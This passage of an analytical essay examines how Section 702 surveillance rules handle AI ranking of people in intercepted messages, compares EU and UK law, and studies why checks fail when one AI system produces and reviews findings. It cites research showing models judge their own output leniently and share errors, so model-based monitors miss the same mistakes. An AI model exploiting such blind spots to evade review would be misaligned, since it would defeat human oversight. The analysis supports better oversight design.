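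Judges disagree about how much each query matters under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In *Hasbajrami* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that every query about an American has to be reasonable in its own right. By 2011, one part of the programme was taking in almost 250 million emails a year, and the judges wrote that a store of that size, open to searches on request, "begins to look more like a dragnet". The surveillance court holds instead that the procedures, taken together, make the queries reasonable. The Texas note agrees with the surveillance court, arguing that messages swept up in the pursuit of foreign targets reveal less about an American than a seized phone would. Both courts look for the intrusion at the query, which matters more for software than their disagreement does, because anything an agency can define as something other than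 a query receives much less scrutiny.

### What the NSA lets a machine do

In 2023, the NSA rewrote its procedures to define "processing" and exclude it from the definition of a query. The definition has two criteria for inclusion and two exceptions.

The first part covers "any action necessary to convert" raw intercepts "into an intelligible form". Transcribing or translating the man's voice message would qualify. This is hard to object to, since nobody can search a recording until it is legible.

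The second part covers "any machine-initiated action designed to identify, curate, label, or organize" the information. Some of these verbs describe analysis. A person who labeled the voice message "weapons" would have decided what "delivery" meant. Software may do the same to every message in the database, and the NSA's definition does not count that as a search.

The first exclusion covers any action that "presents information for human inspection". When the software shows an analyst the sister's message, that action does not count as processing, and the query rules can apply.

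Under the second exclusion, an action is not processing if, with no human inspection, it "produces and makes affirmative use of information" for investigation, intelligence analysis or prevention. Read literally, the "and" means that a program can produce a finding about the sister, such as a probability that she belongs to a smuggling ring, and remain within processing as long as it does not use the finding. If a second program reads that probability and moves her messages up a queue, lawyers could disagree about whether this is affirmative use or organising.

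The statute contains no exception for processing. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* points out that the NSA's wording could therefore allow intelligence analysis outside the limits Congress set, although its author thinks the court was right to approve it.

### Why the court approved it

The court based its April 2023 opinion on the statute's definition of a query as the use of terms to retrieve information. It treated everything from the use of the terms to the retrieval as a single action, and found that the intrusion comes at the end, when someone or something inspects or uses the information. Until then, messages that software has only made searchable remain uninspected and unused.

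The court said that automated analysis could seriously disadvantage Americans even if no person inspected the messages. Its example was an algorithm that adds an American to the no-fly list by itself. The second exclusion keeps such a system under the query rules.

On the constitutional question, the court weighed the government's strong interest in foreign intelligence against what it considered a minimal intrusion, and added that automated processing may even protect privacy. The classified NSA system it was reviewing automatically extracts smaller datasets from a larger pool. Analysts must still submit queries to see anything in the smaller datasets, which are less likely to contain Americans' information. If analysts would otherwise search the whole pool, this protects most of the people in it. It is less reassuring for an American whose messages end up in a smaller dataset, because an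 analyst is then more likely to read them, and the query rules did not govern the sorting that put them there.

In 2024, the court considered a classified CIA system that mines Section 702 data as it arrives. An analyst has to opt in to the system when submitting a query, and it returns only information related to the query's terms. The court found the system similar enough to what it had approved for the NSA and applied the same reasoning, even though the CIA's procedures, unlike the NSA's, contain no separate category of processing.

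The redactions hide what these tools are, but the Texas note infers that they resemble a search engine with a language model added. An ordinary search engine keeps an index of which documents contain which words. The newer kind also uses a model to turn each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that documents about similar things get similar numbers. The engine turns the user's question into numbers too, then fetches and ranks the documents with the closest numbers. With such a tool, a search for "bakery supplies" could find a message about flour that contains neither word.

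This is an informed guess, but it fits leaked documents about older NSA search systems and the published description of the CIA tool, which prepares data when it arrives and then waits for a query. Patel writes, however, that if the court has analysed the use of AI in Section 702 surveillance, the analysis is still classified. The two accounts are compatible because the published passages describe what the tools may do, not how they do it.

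### Privacy as something a person sees

The court never explained why a machine's review of a message should intrude less than a person's. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries* explains the difference by arguing that privacy is at stake only when information becomes observable. A message and the software's inferences from it affect nobody while they stay inside an automated system. Legal scrutiny should begin when an analyst sees the message or the system does something in the world because of it.

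The theory borrows from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who interprets the Supreme Court's cases as tying a search to human observation in the 2026 article *Data Scanning and the Fourth Amendment*. According to the note, Kerr would judge the whole process, from query to output, by the facts the output states or implies. But Kerr expressly excludes queries that use AI, because nobody can see how such a system reached its output. The note therefore goes beyond Kerr's argument when it applies the theory to language models.

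Older versions of the theory were stricter. The judge Richard Posner argued that a machine cannot invade privacy by itself. The no-fly list is a problem for this view, because the algorithm harms the traveller before anyone has learned anything from her messages. The Texas note avoids this problem by counting the listing itself as observable.

The theory is plainly right in part, since few people feel that their spam filter has been reading their email, though mechanically it has. It also gives lawmakers a definite moment to attach duties to, which most talk of privacy does not. But the note defines "observable" so broadly that it includes anything a person can interact with. At the airport, the traveller and the staff observe the refusal to let her board, but her messages remain hidden. If any consequence makes information observable, then the theory is about when software affects people.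 That may well be a better theory, but it no longer explains why it should matter that nobody looked at the information. The note concedes in a footnote that being on a no-fly list is not purely a privacy harm.

The note also concludes that human analysts must remain the ones who query, because the rules require a factual reason before anyone accesses the data and current AI systems probably cannot give one without looking at the data first. This seems too confident. A language model that receives a tip from an allied service could write "this number appeared on a phone seized from a smuggler" without touching the database. The note allows for this possibility, which undermines its conclusion. On its reading, the court required a person only because the statute demands reasons in advance, and did not consider whether human involvement was valuable in itself. If software can supply those reasons,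 that reading no longer requires a human to run the query.

### Searching without a name

Patel objects that language models erode the limits on searching. The special protections for Americans apply when somebody types an American's name, email address or other identifier, which also creates the record that an auditor later reads. But a language model matches text by its meaning. In Patel's example, an official asks who is organising a protest, and the model picks out someone whose messages never use the word "protest" and whose name nobody entered. The model can also write and refine its own search terms.

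For example, an analyst might ask who could be helping the man with his deliveries, and the model would return the sister in Detroit because she once offered to call a supplier. Since the analyst never typed her name, nobody would have asked the NSA's lawyers for approval, and the log would show only a question about deliveries.

On the court's reading, retrieving her messages is still a query, so the analyst still needs a foreign-intelligence purpose and a recorded reason. But the analyst no longer has to give a reason for looking at her in particular. An agency could repair the log by recording which Americans appeared in the results, but only after the analyst had seen them.

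Two other protections have the same weakness. Intelligence reports usually replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader must ask the agency that wrote the report for the name, which logs the request. A model that reads several reports together may identify USP1 without a request. Agencies must also delete most unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds in writing that it serves a foreign-intelligence need. A model can draft these findings faster than an official can read them, which would put the official in a similar position to the officer with the list of forty names.

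The complaint about masking is consistent with the observability theory. Once the analyst learns who USP1 is, something private has become observable, and the rule fails only because it is triggered by a formal request instead of by the disclosure. The theory offers much less basis for objecting to retention. If a program extends the retention of the sister's messages by twenty years and nobody opens them, then on this theory nothing has happened to her yet.

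### Ten names out of two million

A system that ranks everyone but shows an analyst only a few names is a harder case for both sides. Suppose the database contains messages from two million people. The software reads all of the messages, scores each person on how likely they are to be supplying the militia, and shows an analyst the ten highest-scoring names, with the sister's in seventh place.

Under the NSA's definition, whether the same scoring falls under the query rules depends largely on what starts it. If the software scores everyone each night on its own, the scoring looks like a machine-initiated action that labels and organises information, and so counts as processing. The query begins only when the analyst asks for the list in the morning. But if she types the question herself and the software scores two million people in response, the scoring would seem to be part of the query,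 because the court treats everything from the terms to the retrieval as one action. Somebody could then object that the search was too broad.

In both versions, the analyst has to record a reason before she sees the names. She can honestly write that she wants to find the militia's suppliers and that there is good evidence it has some. This explains why she asked the question, but not why she is now looking at a woman in Detroit. The software chose the woman, and the recorded reason would have been the same whichever ten names had come up.

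Under the observability theory, the ten people on the list have lost some privacy and the other 1,999,990 have not, even though the software read everything they wrote. Kerr's point about implied facts adds a little to this, because the list also reveals that everyone else scored lower. Among two million people, that reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But if the analyst ran the same ranking on the man's twelve closest relatives, she would learn something about the two left off the list of ten.

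The theory's answer seems roughly right for a single run of the system, but less convincing once the system is in daily use. At ten names per question, fifty analysts who each ask 20 questions a day could see up to 10,000 names between them, and an administrator could raise the limit to a hundred names per question by changing one setting. The system has already scored everybody, so the theory's boundary of privacy is, in practice, a display setting plus whatever rules the agency has about using it.

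Patel's objection is clearly right about the sister. It is less obvious what it shows about someone whom the software scored near zero and whose messages no one will ever open. One possible answer is that people write less freely when they know software is scoring them, but this depends on their knowing about the programme. Patel's better answer is that language models can build detailed profiles of people's beliefs and associations, which an administration could use against its perceived enemies. An official who wanted a list of critics would once have needed many analysts, some of whom might have refused or leaked the plan. With a ranking system in place, he only needs to change what it searches for. Someone who scored near zero for supplying a militia may then score very high as a critic.

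The observability theory sets a sound minimum, because a rule that does not apply even when an analyst sees the names offers no protection. But it is a poor guide to where regulation should begin, because the software has already selected the names by the time the analyst sees them.

### Passenger data in the European Union

The EU's Court of Justice took a different view in June 2022, in a Belgian human-rights group's challenge to the screening of air passengers (C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains*). Under an EU directive meant to find people involved in terrorism or serious crime, airlines send their booking data to a national unit, where software checks passengers against police databases and criteria that officials have set in advance. The court upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly.

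The EU Court of Justice counted the automated assessment of everyone who flies as part of a serious interference with their rights, though no official looks at most of the results. This directly contradicts the observability theory. The 1,999,990 people ranked below the top ten would have a legal complaint before the Court, and the government would have to show that ranking them was necessary and proportionate.

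The directive requires a person to review each match individually, by non-automated means, before the unit passes it on for action. Under the court's reading, states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for deciding whether a match concerns someone who may be involved in serious crime, and for detecting whether the software discriminates. The unit must document the review. Authorities may not act against a passenger on the automated result alone and should, where appropriate, prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's.

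The judges had evidence that the reviews mattered. According to European Commission figures they cited, reviewers in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people the software had flagged were false matches, so they were not simply approving its results. The figures do not measure how many false matches the reviewers let through, or how many dangerous passengers the software never flagged, since nobody reviews a passenger without a match. Some of the matches were also easier to check. A reviewer who sees that a passenger shares a wanted man's name but is thirty years younger can dismiss the match in a minute, whereas there is no similarly quick way to check a result that says a woman in Detroit scored seventh.

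The court dealt with this partly by restricting the software. Because the directive refers to criteria set in advance, the court ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention. It also warned that people may be unable to tell why an opaque program produced a match, which would leave the passenger with no effective way to contest it. That concern clearly applies to language models, but a government could argue that the ban on self-learning systems does not, because a model stays the same once its developers have finished training it.

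The ruling is about policing, and EU law largely leaves national security to the member states. But the court has applied EU law where a state makes private companies carry out surveillance for national security. In 2020, it ruled on a French law that had telecoms companies run automated analysis for the intelligence services. The court required a human to re-examine any positive result individually before the authorities took a measure against the person concerned.

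### Selecting for examination in the United Kingdom

The main rule in Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 applies when an agency selects intercepted messages for examination, after collecting them and before reading them. A minister issues a warrant for bulk interception, and a judicial commissioner must approve it. Under section 152, the agency may select material only for operational purposes specified in the warrant, and each selection must be necessary and proportionate. Analysts need a further warrant to select the content of messages by criteria that refer to an individual known to be in the British Islands, if the aim is to find that person's communications.

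The word "selection" suits a ranking system better than the American word "terms" does. A program that picks ten people's messages out of two million for an analyst to read has selected them, whatever query the analyst typed, and the agency must be able to justify the selection as proportionate. The scoring that precedes selection is harder to classify. The Act does not treat it as a separate event with its own safeguards, so the agency would presumably describe it as preparation for a selection.

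The additional protection for people in Britain has the same gap that Patel found in the American rules. The criterion "most likely to be supplying the militia" does not refer to any individual. If the sister lived in Leeds, the software could put her seventh on the list without anyone using a criterion that referred to her. An analyst who then wanted to search for the rest of her messages by name would need the further warrant, and could cite her place on the list when applying for it.

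In *Big Brother Watch* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the UK, described bulk interception as a gradual process rather than setting a single threshold. The court said the intrusion grows at each stage, from initial collection through automated selection to an analyst's examination. This describes the ranking system more accurately than the observability theory does, because the two million can have lost a little privacy and the ten much more. But it is harder to turn into a rule, because someone still has to decide how much protection a small intrusion on two million people deserves.

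### After the June 2026 deadline

Congress had a chance to settle the American question in 2026, when Section 702 came up for renewal. In April, after the Senate rejected a three-year renewal, Congress extended the law by 45 days, to 12 June. The House failed to pass another short extension on 11 June, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026), and the law expired.

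The surveillance carried on because the law lets collection continue for as long as the court's latest annual approval lasts, and companies still have to comply, as McDaniel explains. Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026) reported that the court had renewed its approval in March, so the agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. On 20 November, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026), the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress arrived, while Senator Ron Wyden and other critics opposed doing so without major reforms. Critics have sought a warrant requirement for searches about Americans longer than any other reform. If the requirement applied only when someone queried an American's name, it would miss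 the sister, just as the present rule does.

No statute yet deals with AI in Section 702 surveillance, according to Patel. Since 2024, the court has ruled twice on tools that raise the closely related question of whether filtering a set of messages counts as searching it. The first ruling, in March 2025, concerned an FBI filtering tool. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), a briefing from an advocacy group, the tool let FBI staff search for Americans without recording a reason, getting approval or adding to the official count. Justice Department overseers learned of it in August 2024, and the department reported that it had switched the tool off in early 2025. When the government published the opinion in September 2025, ODNI (2025), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, stressed the court's remark that the FBI's reforms seemed to be improving its compliance.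 The Brennan Center replies that the figures behind any improvement are incomplete because nobody counted or audited the searches made through the tool.

The second ruling, of 17 March 2026, is secret. The American Prospect (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the judge objected to tools that agencies had "created to allow analysts to process messages", and the Brennan Center says that the NSA and the CIA reportedly use such tools, as well as the FBI. The word "process" may be significant given the 2023 definition, but it may be the reporters' word, and no public account establishes that the tools use AI. If the judge held that an analyst who filters messages is querying them, the 2023 exception covers less than it appeared to. Software could still sort the data before an analyst sees it, but the analyst would need a recorded reason each time she narrowed the results to a particular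 American.

Wyden (2026) wrote in a letter to other senators on 3 June that the opinion describes serious abuses affecting Americans' rights, and that the administration had refused the Senate intelligence committee leaders' request to publish it by 15 May. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that by 24 September the government was almost two weeks past the legal deadline for declassifying it. The government was still withholding the opinion on 29 October, when Laperruque (2026) accused it of breaking the law to conceal its own misconduct, in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* Until the opinion is released, lawyers outside government have to work from the 2023 and 2024 opinions, which the court may since have narrowed.

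## What is lost when the same system produces and checks information

The query rules determine when an analyst may look at the sister's messages, but not whether the software was right to rank her seventh. The agency needs a check for that, and a check is most useful when the checker would not have made the same mistake. Intelligence agencies have long tried to achieve this by separating producing from checking, so that whoever verifies a finding did not make it and does not rely only on the same data and methods. An agency can now lose that separation without noticing, because one system can write a finding and review it a few seconds later, and the file will still record two steps.

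### A different person, method or source

A two-page summary might say that a man with a bakery arranges weapons shipments. The simplest precaution is to have a second analyst read it. They may spot a date that does not fit, or an unsupported inference that the first analyst made at the end of a long shift. But if the translation software turned a dialect word for "sacks" into "crates", both analysts will read "crates" and may think of rifles.

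A different method could catch that error, even using the same intercepts. A linguist who listens to the recordings will hear "sacks". But if the phone belongs to the man's cousin, she will translate the words correctly and still attribute them to the wrong man.

Only different evidence, such as the phone company's billing records or an informant who knows the family, could expose the mix-up about the phone. This kind of separation usually takes the most resources, and often the agency has no second source.

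The mistranslation and the mix-up are shared-cause errors, which the producer and the checker both make because they rely on the same data, model or assumption. The two analysts could both make these errors even if they were rivals.

### How agencies have arranged second looks

Much of the effort goes into evaluating sources. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015) says that a report should describe whatever affects a source's credibility, including its access, its motivation and the chance that an adversary is practising deception. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements*, requires analysts to take their description of a secret source from the original source document and explain any substantial change. This makes it harder for a refugee who heard something from a colleague to be misdescribed as a well-placed official when the report is repeated.

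Peer review comes next, and under Directive 203 reports should include significant disagreements between agencies. Each agency must also run a programme that evaluates finished reports against the standards. Analysts who think a report is biased or politicised can complain to an ombuds, who may hold no other post in ODNI. This restriction keeps the ombuds's incentives separate, which matters when the person best placed to find a mistake works for the person who made it.

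American targeting staff check targets in two stages. In vetting, other analysts assess whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. In validation, staff assess whether attacking it would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. A lawyer who validates a target mostly relies on the facts in the file, so her approval adds little protection against an error such as a wrong address.

Directive 203 mostly makes analysts show their work so that somebody else could check it. It does not require reviewers to use a different method or different evidence, and even the way analysts show their work has been uneven. According to NIU, the intelligence agencies' own university, the first version in 2007 required analysts to state their confidence but did not define the levels, and agencies used them inconsistently.

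Software can also present the evidence behind its conclusions. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) sets out what a generative tool would have to do to meet two of the directive's nine tradecraft standards. One requirement is to separate facts from characterisations. If a surveillance team reports that a suspect ran red lights and drove the wrong way down a one-way street, the tool must pass on those details, not just the word "evasively". In McMahon's example, a later report establishes that somebody else was driving, which careful formatting of the first report could not have revealed.

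### Counting the errors that get through

The number of wrong items that pass a check is:

items × error rate × chance that the checker misses an error

Suppose software produces 1,000 findings and 100 of them are wrong. A checker who misses 20% of errors lets 20 through. A second, equally good checker whose mistakes are independent of the first's would miss 20% of those, leaving 4.

Now suppose that half of the 100 errors share a cause and the checker always misses them. Those 50 pass along with 10 of the others, so 60 errors remain. A second checker that misses the same 50 catches only eight more and leaves 52.

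| Wrong findings that pass | One check | Two checks | Any number of checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared causes | 20 | 4 | approaches 0 |
| Half of errors shared | 60 | 52 | never below 50 |
| A quarter of errors shared | 40 | 28 | never below 25 |

Part of the increase from 20 to 60 comes from the first checker alone, which misses 60% of all errors, more than claimed. The effect of sharing appears at the second check, where 52 errors get through instead of the 36 expected if the two checkers each missed 60% independently.

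Ordinary testing can hide the problem. If an agency plants wrong dates and false citations to test its reviewers, it will measure a miss rate of 20% and expect 4 errors to survive two checks, but 52 will survive. Assuming the checkers never reject a correct finding, a commander would estimate the chance that a twice-checked finding is wrong at less than one in 200, when the true chance is about one in 18.

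These percentages are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. An agency that removes the shared cause from half of the 50 errors does better with one checker than with any number of checkers who have the original blind spot.

### How automation creates shared causes

The simplest way for an error to affect both the analysis and the check is for both to rely on the same database. Software nominates a building as a target because an old entry lists it as a barracks. A conscientious reviewer looks the building up, finds the same entry, and approves. The reviewer has followed the procedure but has confirmed only that the software copied the entry correctly. Press reports attribute a 2026 strike on a school in Iran to outdated target data.

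The same model may also write and review an analysis, as the CIA's planned AI "coworkers" might. If a model treats "crates" as a sign of weapons while drafting, there is little reason to expect it to object to that inference while reviewing.

A less visible problem arises when machine-generated text is later used as a source. A model summarises the forty-second voice message, and somebody files the summary as a report. A month later, another system retrieves both, and a new assessment cites the message and the report. One remark about Thursday now looks like two pieces of evidence. Human analysts have long had this problem, known as circular reporting, but software can produce far more text to circulate. In *The Incalculable Element*, a sceptical article in the CIA's journal, Brown (2024) warned of a world in which AI systems both generate and consume content until everything starts to sound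 alike.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an essay by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programmes, describes software that records each item's source, the system action that surfaced it and every analyst decision about it. With that record, a reviewer could trace two citations back to the same message.

The essay proposes merging source handling and judgement into one operation. It argues that the old division was a fiction because deciding which source to believe was always part of analysis. This description is largely right. But if one analyst, in one program, both decides that a source is credible and draws the conclusion, the agency needs someone else to challenge the work. The essay insists that judgement remain human, because a model's account of its own reasoning may not accurately reflect how it reached its answer. For the same reason, a reviewer should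 not treat a model's explanation as evidence that its conclusion is sound.

Finally, reviewers may see only what the system selected. This problem is older than language models. By 2004, software searched the agencies' databases each day and assembled a reading file for each American analyst. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, argues that generative tools now affect analysis earlier, by influencing how an analyst frames the problem and which options she considers. If the tool's first output is a list of weapons the man could be moving, the reviewer may try to decide between rifles and mortars without asking whether he is moving weapons at all.

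### Do different models make different mistakes?

Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that buying a second model from another company to check the first would give an agency a less independent check than it might expect.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how hundreds of models had answered multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend, and also found that models acting as judges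 gave higher scores to models similar to themselves. An agency that buys the two most accurate models may therefore get two that are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Adding more models does not reliably help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer, but the majority did not always choose it.

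Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used a task closer to intelligence work. Nine models from seven families had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, much as an analyst decides whether a message supports a claim. Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and calculated how many independent votes the panel was worth:

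number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation between their errors)

Nine model judges with an average correlation of 0.391 provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise that figure above about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. An agency that treated unanimous answers as nearly certain would have been wrong about one time in eleven.

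Newer models also fail on the same problems. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, though Chen had estimated only 2.3% from the overlap between pairs of models. The count is small, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the result is a reason not to test checkers only in pairs and assume that a larger group will catch what the pairs miss.

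A different type of software may not be an independent check either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper kind of automated grader and found that their errors were correlated. The paper could not separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading and disagreement among the human raters. Faulty answer keys are another possible cause. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that different models tended to misestimate the same quantities in the same direction, which would also happen if the answer keys were wrong. Some of what researchers count as shared error may therefore be models agreeing on the correct answer.

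How much would a second model family be worth? Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two checkers both accept the same false claim. If their miss rates are p and q, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, it is:

p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors, the chance that both miss the same error is 4% plus 16% × ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. When researchers read models' verdicts from their internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. At a 20% miss rate, that would reduce the errors that pass both checks from about ten in a hundred to about eight. In the researchers' own data, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell less, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the verdicts the mixed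 pairs did slightly worse. The correlation accounted for only about half of the errors that both models accepted, so choosing a more diverse partner can easily bring no benefit if that partner is less accurate.

### A model reviewing its own work

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested how well models check their own work by placing the same mistake either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. Fourteen open models were on average 64.5% less likely to reach the right answer when the mistake was in their own text, though they had the knowledge to correct it. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the gap. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models often rated their work more leniently in the conversation where they produced it than in a new one.

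Opening a fresh conversation is therefore a sensible precaution that takes almost no effort, but the model checking the draft still has the same knowledge as the one that wrote it. Tsui also collected models' own mistakes and presented them as coming from outside. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them.

Researchers had reported that models favour their own answers when choosing between two. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, re-ran four of these experiments with a control that replaced the judge's wrong answer with a different model's wrong answer to the same question. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained, even though the judge no longer had an answer of its own to prefer. Some of the favouritism was real, but mostly the judges were choosing badly on questions they could not answer, which an agency cannot fix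 by hiding the author's name from the reviewing model.

### People fail together too

Defenders of automated review can reply that human analysts also share mistakes, citing one of the worst intelligence failures in American history. The presidential commission's *Case Study* on Iraq describes how the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, which gave the agencies' combined view, judged that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme and possessed biological weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's summary, investigators reported after the invasion that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons and had not restarted any of the programmes.

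The estimate had gone through most of the checks described above. Several agencies worked on it, their experts could argue over the draft, and dissenters could record their objections. According to the findings published by the Acronym Institute, the Senate intelligence committee nevertheless concluded that a collective "group think" had led analysts, collectors and managers to presume that Iraq had active programmes, so the people at each layer reviewed the evidence with the same presumption.

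The evidence was shared too. According to the National Security Archive, a key part of the case on biological weapons rested on a single agent, code-named Curveball, whose credibility was already in serious doubt. The Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports that one CIA officer told the commission that the head of operations had told her judgements about Curveball "should be made by analysts". He told the commission that he knew of problems in handling Curveball, but not that the biological assessments depended mainly on Curveball. So the people who gathered the intelligence had doubts, and at least one of their leaders didn't know how much those doubts mattered. *After the Intelligence Cycle* has a point here, since keeping collectors and analysts apart did harm because the doubts were not passed on with the reports.

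The agencies behind the estimate disagreed about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most thought the tubes were for enriching uranium. The Energy Department, which has specialists in that technology, judged that they probably were not, and the State Department's analysts agreed. The tubes were in fact for conventional rockets. The Energy Department had used a different method and caught the error, but it still shared the other agencies' presumption that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

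The Iraq case shows that every layer of human review can fail at once, but not how often that happens. As a rough comparison, human annotators on the sentence task in Kohli's experiment were worth about 5.8 independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the nine models on the same measure. The human figure is somewhat inflated because the right answer was whatever most annotators chose. The annotators also weren't working under pressure from superiors or an approaching war.

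In 2002, the State and Energy Departments had their own staff, with their own training, and some of them dissented. If every agency licenses the same model, a weakness in reading one dialect will affect all of them at once, and coordination between agencies will do little to catch it.

### Building separation back in

An agency can design its checks so that they fail in different ways. The easiest step is to have a second model review the first model's analysis in a fresh conversation, without seeing the first model's explanation. The agency should choose the second model by measuring which errors both models miss. It can run all its checks on old cases with known outcomes and count the cases that every check got wrong. Chen proves that no method of voting or choosing between models' answers can get those cases right.

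However, intelligence agencies often don't know the outcome. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial substitute, which is to give each checker a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as "the owner of this phone is the man with the bakery" and "the owner of this phone is somebody else". A checker that accepts both claims must be wrong about one. If two checkers each accept both claims, the agency has found a shared error without knowing who owns the phone. The test misses the more dangerous case, in which both checkers confidently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

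Separate data can expose errors that every reader of the same file would share. The agency can give reviewers the original recordings, let them search beyond the selected messages, and require at least one piece of evidence that did not come through the same database. To check how an old database entry labels a building, for example, the agency might give a recent photograph to an analyst who has not seen the label. These steps take time and money, so an agency would have to reserve them for findings with serious consequences.

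A reviewer whose manager counts finished reports has a reason not to find problems, and a company that supplies both the drafting model and the reviewing model has little reason to disclose the mistakes both models make. An agency could put the reviewers under a different manager and buy the reviewing model from a different supplier. Pfaff recommends combining several models with human judgement, devil's advocates, structured techniques for considering alternatives and later reviews of mistaken judgements. Given the evidence about correlated errors, the extra models are probably the least valuable of these measures.

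With enough effort, these measures could make the checking of names, places, dates and translations better than it was when a tired colleague read the draft. They help much less with an assumption that everybody holds, because the people who design the tests hold it too. In 2002, an evaluator planting errors in a draft on Iraq would have been unlikely to include the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. No arrangement of reviewers can supply a second source when the agency has only one. If the case against the man depends entirely on one phone, it is still a single-source finding after nine models have checked the messages, and the report should describe it that way.

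## How well people catch a machine's mistakes

After nine models have checked the messages about the man with the bakery, an agency will usually still want a person to approve the result. This ought to help because people make different mistakes from models, but the reviewer has normally seen the software's answer by then, and it may influence her. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should raise doubt. It leads people to act on wrong advice (an error of commission) and to overlook problems the machine did not flag (an error of omission). The experiments closest to military work measure only errors of commission, so they leave out errors of omission such as never learning about the flour message.

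### Friend, enemy or civilian

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or enemy, with seven or ten seconds per picture. After answering, most received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The advice was right or wrong at random. People who knew almost nothing about AI changed their answers after its advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with a little more background and fell to 16% among the most knowledgeable. A little knowledge may make people easier to sway, though the differences are small. Because changing an answer was sometimes correct, these rates do not measure how many errors people let through.

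Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured that directly in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. They looked only at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see that the advice was wrong by checking the picture against a guide. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences.

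This is encouraging, because cadets are closer to working officers than anyone else in these experiments. They also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description had little effect on the public. But the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets had also chosen an army career, knew more about AI, and took the test three years after the public did.

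In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and chose whether to fire a missile. The robot told them it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random.

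When the robot gave a different answer, the 135 people in the first experiment reversed theirs in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. The 423 people in the second experiment reversed theirs 67.3% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. A lifelike robot had little more influence than a machine that displayed its answer as text.

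Part of the gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants comes from how the studies counted. Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas Kahn and colleagues counted all wrong advice, including advice that matched a cadet's own mistake. It probably matters more that the cadets had a guide to check, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. Being unsure, they had good reason to listen to a second opinion, and they had no way of knowing it was worthless.

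### Supervising AI agents

Those experiments used mock advisers. Studies of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, use systems closer to current software, but their participants are mostly programmers and ordinary users.

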